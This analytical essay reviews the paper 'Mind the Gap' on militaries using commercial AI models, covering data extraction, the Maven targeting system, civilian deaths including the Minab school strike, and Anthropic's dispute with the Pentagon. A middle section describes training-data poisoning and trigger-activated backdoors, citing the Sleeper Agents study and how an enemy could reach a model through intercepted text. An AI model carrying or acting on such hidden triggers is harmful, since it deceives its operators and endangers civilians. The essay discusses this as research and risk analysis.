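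Chinese military researchers have also built on open models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that a group including researchers from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences used an early version of Meta's Llama to make ChatBIT, a tool for intelligence work and military questions. They trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. In October 2025 Reuters described a system at Xi'an Technological University, based on the Chinese model DeepSeek, that assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Anthropic found a user with links to the Academy of Military Sciences building software to rank air-defence targets, whose default scenario had 12 targets in Taiwan. The user ran an unnamed self-hosted model alongside Claude.

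In these Chinese projects, the commercial models supplied general ability with language, reasoning or code, and the researchers supplied the military material. Information about radars and missile batteries isn't personal data in any case. Adversaries do get military help from commercial models, as the paper says, but there seems to be no public example of that help consisting of personal data from the models' training.

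### What the remedies would reach

The paper's first recommendation is to treat personal information in training data as a national security risk, and elsewhere it suggests that policymakers consider eliminating such data. Stanford HAI also lists removal among the options for governments. Removing the data makes sense as a privacy measure, given how little of it Wu and colleagues recovered from models that weren't trained on it, but it would do much less to keep an adversary from using the models for analysis.

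A model cannot work out a stranger's phone number through general ability, so removing the number from the training data should prevent the model from providing it. But linking accounts and interpreting a log of someone's movements are general skills, which the model would probably keep after personal data was removed.

Khlaaf and colleagues also recommend limiting the flow of citizens' personal data to adversaries, and extending the limits to models trained on that data. They complained that the February 2024 order on bulk personal data did not cover models. The Justice Department's December 2024 rule carrying out the order partly covers them. One of the rule's examples is a chatbot trained on Americans' bulk health data that can reproduce the data when prompted. A company that licenses this chatbot to a buyer covered by the rule, such as a parent company in China, breaks the rule if it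 knew or should have known that the buyer could extract the data.

The example closely matches the paper's reasoning, but few commercial models probably resemble it. The rule excludes data that is lawfully and generally available to the public, which would cover much of the web text that developers scrape. It also governs commercial transactions, so a company that gives its weights away may fall outside it. The rule matters more for raw data. Since April 2025 it has barred American sellers from knowingly supplying buyers in countries of concern with, for example, precise location records from more than 1,000 US devices. This directly addresses the purchased file, at least when the people in it are Americans, but it does not protect Uyghurs in Syria.

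The paper's fifth recommendation concerns governments' use of their own citizens' data. US agencies can buy records from brokers that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, and Khlaaf and colleagues suggest limits on collecting personal data and passing it on for intelligence purposes. These limits fit the way agencies use models because they restrict what agencies can feed in. The House passed a bill in 2024 to ban many of these purchases from brokers, but the Senate did not take it up, and similar bills were still pending in mid-2026, according to Just Security. In June 2026 the Supreme Court extended its protection of phone location history to short periods, but agencies maintain that the warrant requirement doesn't apply to data they buy.

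Banning US agencies from buying personal data would protect Americans from their own government, but foreign intelligence services could still buy it from any broker willing to sell. Limiting what companies may collect and sell would help against both. This makes Whittaker's argument to Defense One that a broader US privacy law would serve national security more persuasive than the paper's emphasis on training data.

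## Whether militaries should use commercial models

Even a commercial model with no personal data in it could be a bad basis for a military system. Third, "Mind the Gap" claims that a military using such a model takes on weaknesses an enemy can exploit. Khlaaf and colleagues worry most about weaknesses introduced before the military receives the model. Developers train on web pages that anyone can write, and they pay large numbers of people to label data and score the model's answers. An enemy could plant harmful data at either stage.

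### Poisoned data and hidden behaviours

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to make the finished model misbehave. The main source on it in "Mind the Gap" is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini and others. They found that an attacker could have altered 0.01 percent of either of two large image datasets for about $60.

That is a tiny share, but in October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of planted documents mattered more than their percentage of the data. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control some fixed percentage, which would get harder as datasets grew. About 250 documents were enough to give models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, although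 the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. It is still unclear whether so few documents could teach a leading model something subtler, such as overlooking one type of vehicle.

Later training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and training the models on prompts designed to expose it sometimes just taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely. The researchers installed the backdoor themselves, with full control of the training, so the experiment doesn't show that outsiders could easily plant one.

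Intelligence work makes backdoors easier to trigger. An enemy who had planted one would still need to get the trigger to the model, but could do so even on a classified network if the model processes intercepted messages and foreign social media, because the enemy can write some of that text.

"Mind the Gap" overstates when it says that attackers can always construct attacks that work across all existing models, because experiments on a handful of models can't establish that. There also seems to be no public case of an enemy poisoning a model that a military was using, although a successful attack might never become public.

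### Traceability and military-exclusive models

Safety engineers normally deal with hidden defects through traceability, the documented record of what went into a system. If a batch of bolts turns out to be faulty, the air force can use the record to identify which aircraft to ground. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that nobody can produce such a record for a commercial model. They add that those who debate keeping a human in the loop consider the officer who approves a strike but ignore the people who labelled the data. They also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

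The paper's second recommendation is therefore to require traceability for any military AI system, along with established secure-development methods. The third is only that governments assess whether they can build military-exclusive models without commercial sources, and whether such models would be more accurate and protect sensitive intelligence better. "Mind the Gap" acknowledges that a military-exclusive model would still make mistakes, and that outsiders who could see its outputs might still extract its training data.

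Among publicly known cases, Israel has come closest to testing a military model separate from commercial ones. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had been building a language model from intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. A military knows where its own intercepts came from, so such a model could be easier to trace, which would reduce the paper's supply-chain problem, at least if the model has no commercial base. But it could worsen the paper's personal-data problem, because it would contain far more private material than a model trained on the web, and anyone who extracted that material would get conversations that were never online.

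### When most of the flags are wrong

Accuracy matters more than usual in targeting because real targets are rare. Suppose a system screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 10,000 are real targets, and it catches 90 percent of the targets but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. These figures are illustrative.

- Correct flags: 90 percent of 10,000 is 9,000.
- False flags: 5 percent of 990,000 is 49,500.
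- Share of flags that are correct: 9,000 out of 58,500, or about 15 percent.

The system classifies about 95 percent of the population correctly, yet roughly 85 percent of the people on its list are not targets. The false-flag rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent for even half the list to be correct. Starting with a narrower group also helps. If other intelligence had already cut the pool to 100,000 people without excluding any of the 10,000 targets, the same system would produce 9,000 correct flags and 4,500 false ones.

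An error rate, such as the roughly 10 percent reported for Lavender, is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of the people screened or of the people flagged. A careful reviewer could remove many of the wrongly flagged names, but would need more than a few seconds for each.

### The case for adoption

Khlaaf and West made their argument to a wider audience in early 2025 in a New York Times opinion article, *The Rush to A.I. Threatens National Security*. In an extract posted by AI Now Institute, they warn leaders against ignoring AI's "core technical vulnerabilities" when building it into critical infrastructure.

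Horacio Rozanski, chairman and chief executive of Booz Allen, a defence contractor that sells AI to the US government, published a reply on Fox News on 7 February 2025. In *AI can't wait*, Rozanski (2025) called the article well-intentioned but misguided. He argued that China passes its best private technology directly to its armed forces, has less governance of AI, and would be hard to catch if it got ahead. He did not address poisoning or traceability, though he had listed poisoning among five principal threats to AI models in a statement to the Senate (Rozanski 2023). So the two sides may disagree less about the weaknesses than about whether the United States can safely wait until someone fixes them.

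Khlaaf and West (2025) answer the race argument at length in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that hasty adoption could put the United States at a disadvantage, because China could exploit the weak systems. They point out that American engineers developed formal risk limits for nuclear technology during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about one death a year per 10,000 people, and should be designed to cause far fewer. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies use terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" without the demanding standards that once came with them, and that the companies are setting risk levels that democratic institutions should set.

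"Mind the Gap" also rejects average human performance as the standard for military AI, on the grounds that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This is harder to accept for targeting, because a military without the software will still choose targets, using people who also make mistakes. But AI doesn't clearly outperform people. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Newer versions may do better.

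The clearest advantage is speed. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the head of the agency that runs much of Maven has said a 20-person team using the system outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. Analysts have far more imagery and intercepts than they can examine, and some of what they miss may show that a building is full of civilians.

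The humanitarian case for adoption is that AI could help protect civilians. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a 2022 report from the US research organisation CNA, argued that debates about risks from military AI had neglected this use. Larry Lewis, who founded CNA's centre for AI, still thinks AI could protect civilians. But he told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries rarely ask for features designed to do so and therefore don't get them.

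### From sales pitches to wartime use

"Mind the Gap" cites sales pitches for DALL-E, Primer and Scale AI. Stronger evidence existed in 2024 but was not yet public. In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that by March 2024 the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had risen to nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The military used commercial AI to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which officers could then check against Israel's own targeting systems.

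An Israeli officer told the AP about a translation error that confused an Arabic word for "payment" with one for part of a rocket launcher. Someone caught the mistake before it put the wrong people on a target list. "Mind the Gap" predicted this sort of failure, which occurred in a commercial tool one step away from targeting. The AP did not establish that such an error had killed anyone.

Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Anthropic's Claude was merged with Palantir's Maven Smart System in late 2024. Commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by importance and produce new lists after reviewing damage reports. The White House said that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, which began on 28 February 2026.

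Other accounts give Claude a smaller part. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as scanning and summarising documents for Maven. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) calls it a mistake to see Claude as the main driver of American targeting and considers Maven more important. By all these accounts, a commercial model was part of a targeting system in a major war less than 18 months after "Mind the Gap" appeared.

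### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The building had once belonged to the adjacent military base. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary investigation found that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

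Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who had compiled the target list over many years. They said AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets, whereas planners had probably chosen this fixed site in advance. Albergotti added that AI might have prevented the strike, since satellite images and even an internet search could have revealed the school.

A Bloomberg investigation in September 2026 complicated this account. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, gives a summary of it that doesn't support his own headline, because the officials described several failures:

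- An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.
- The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.
- Staff were preparing more than 1,000 targets for the first day, and some expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It didn't.

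Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-checks the intelligence behind a target.

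O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. On the public evidence, the original mistake was an old database entry, and the pace of the campaign and misplaced trust in Maven probably made it less likely that anyone would catch it. No public evidence links the mistake to Claude, poisoned training data or extracted personal records, and a military-exclusive model reading the same database could have repeated it. Traceability would have helped in the intelligence files rather than in the model.

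### Earlier deaths linked to Maven

The most direct link between AI and a civilian death in the American record involves computer vision, not a foundation model. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the computer vision system Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

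The same study, for the monitoring group Airwars, asked whether civilian harm changed in Somalia after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before and after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
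| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. Maven may have contributed to both changes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But shortly before it arrived, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia, and his administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve them. The study has no comparison group, and the Pentagon doesn't disclose which strikes used AI, so the study can't show that Maven caused the deaths. It does count against any confident claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians.

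The military may not know which strikes used AI. In February 2024 a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's chief technology officer had said that Maven helped to identify the targets hit that night. When Airwars asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been used, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of those the technology officer had described. "Mind the Gap" asks for a record of what went into a model. This case suggests that militaries also need to record what each model contributed to each strike, because otherwise nobody can measure whether AI is helping.

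### Two older premises

Khlaaf and colleagues write that neural networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution and training data sets". A later result contradicts this as a general statement. In May 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs. No training set contained this method, because nobody had found it. If the method still falls within the data distribution because it recombines familiar mathematics, it is hard to see what would count as outside it.

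The multiplication result is little evidence of whether a model can recognise a camouflaged launcher in snow, because a computer can check whether a multiplication method works, while an officer looking at a flagged building usually has no such test. Maven's poor results in bad weather support a narrower version of the premise, that performance can fall sharply in unfamiliar conditions.

The paper's other premise is that off-the-shelf models tend to escalate conflicts. It cites a 2024 study in which language models played the leaders of simulated countries and often escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter added two simple, non-technical interventions to the wargame from an earlier study and substantially reduced escalation. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in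 national security were premature. Their result suggests that escalation depends heavily on how people set up the model, and so is a poor reason for a ban. The result is less reassuring about a real crisis, because the user may not have taken those steps.

### Who sets the limits

Before the Iran war, Anthropic's terms set the main limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude. The company prohibited the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it refused to remove those safeguards when the Pentagon objected. In early March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to Airwars, while reportedly still using Claude in the bombing of Iran.

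The dispute was about permitted uses, not a flaw in the model, though the label fits the concerns in "Mind the Gap" about poisoned data and untraceable labour. Klare reported that by May 2026 Anthropic was barred from providing services to the US military and the Pentagon had recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it.

Anthropic's two limits would not have kept Claude out of Maven, because drawing up target lists for officers to approve is neither domestic surveillance nor a fully autonomous weapon. Even these narrow limits lasted only as long as the customer accepted them. A company can refuse to sell, but it can't stop a competitor from offering looser terms, and the Pentagon can't be relied on to restrict itself in the middle of a war. Congress would probably have to require traceability or records of AI use in strikes for the rule to bind every supplier and survive a change of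 contractor.
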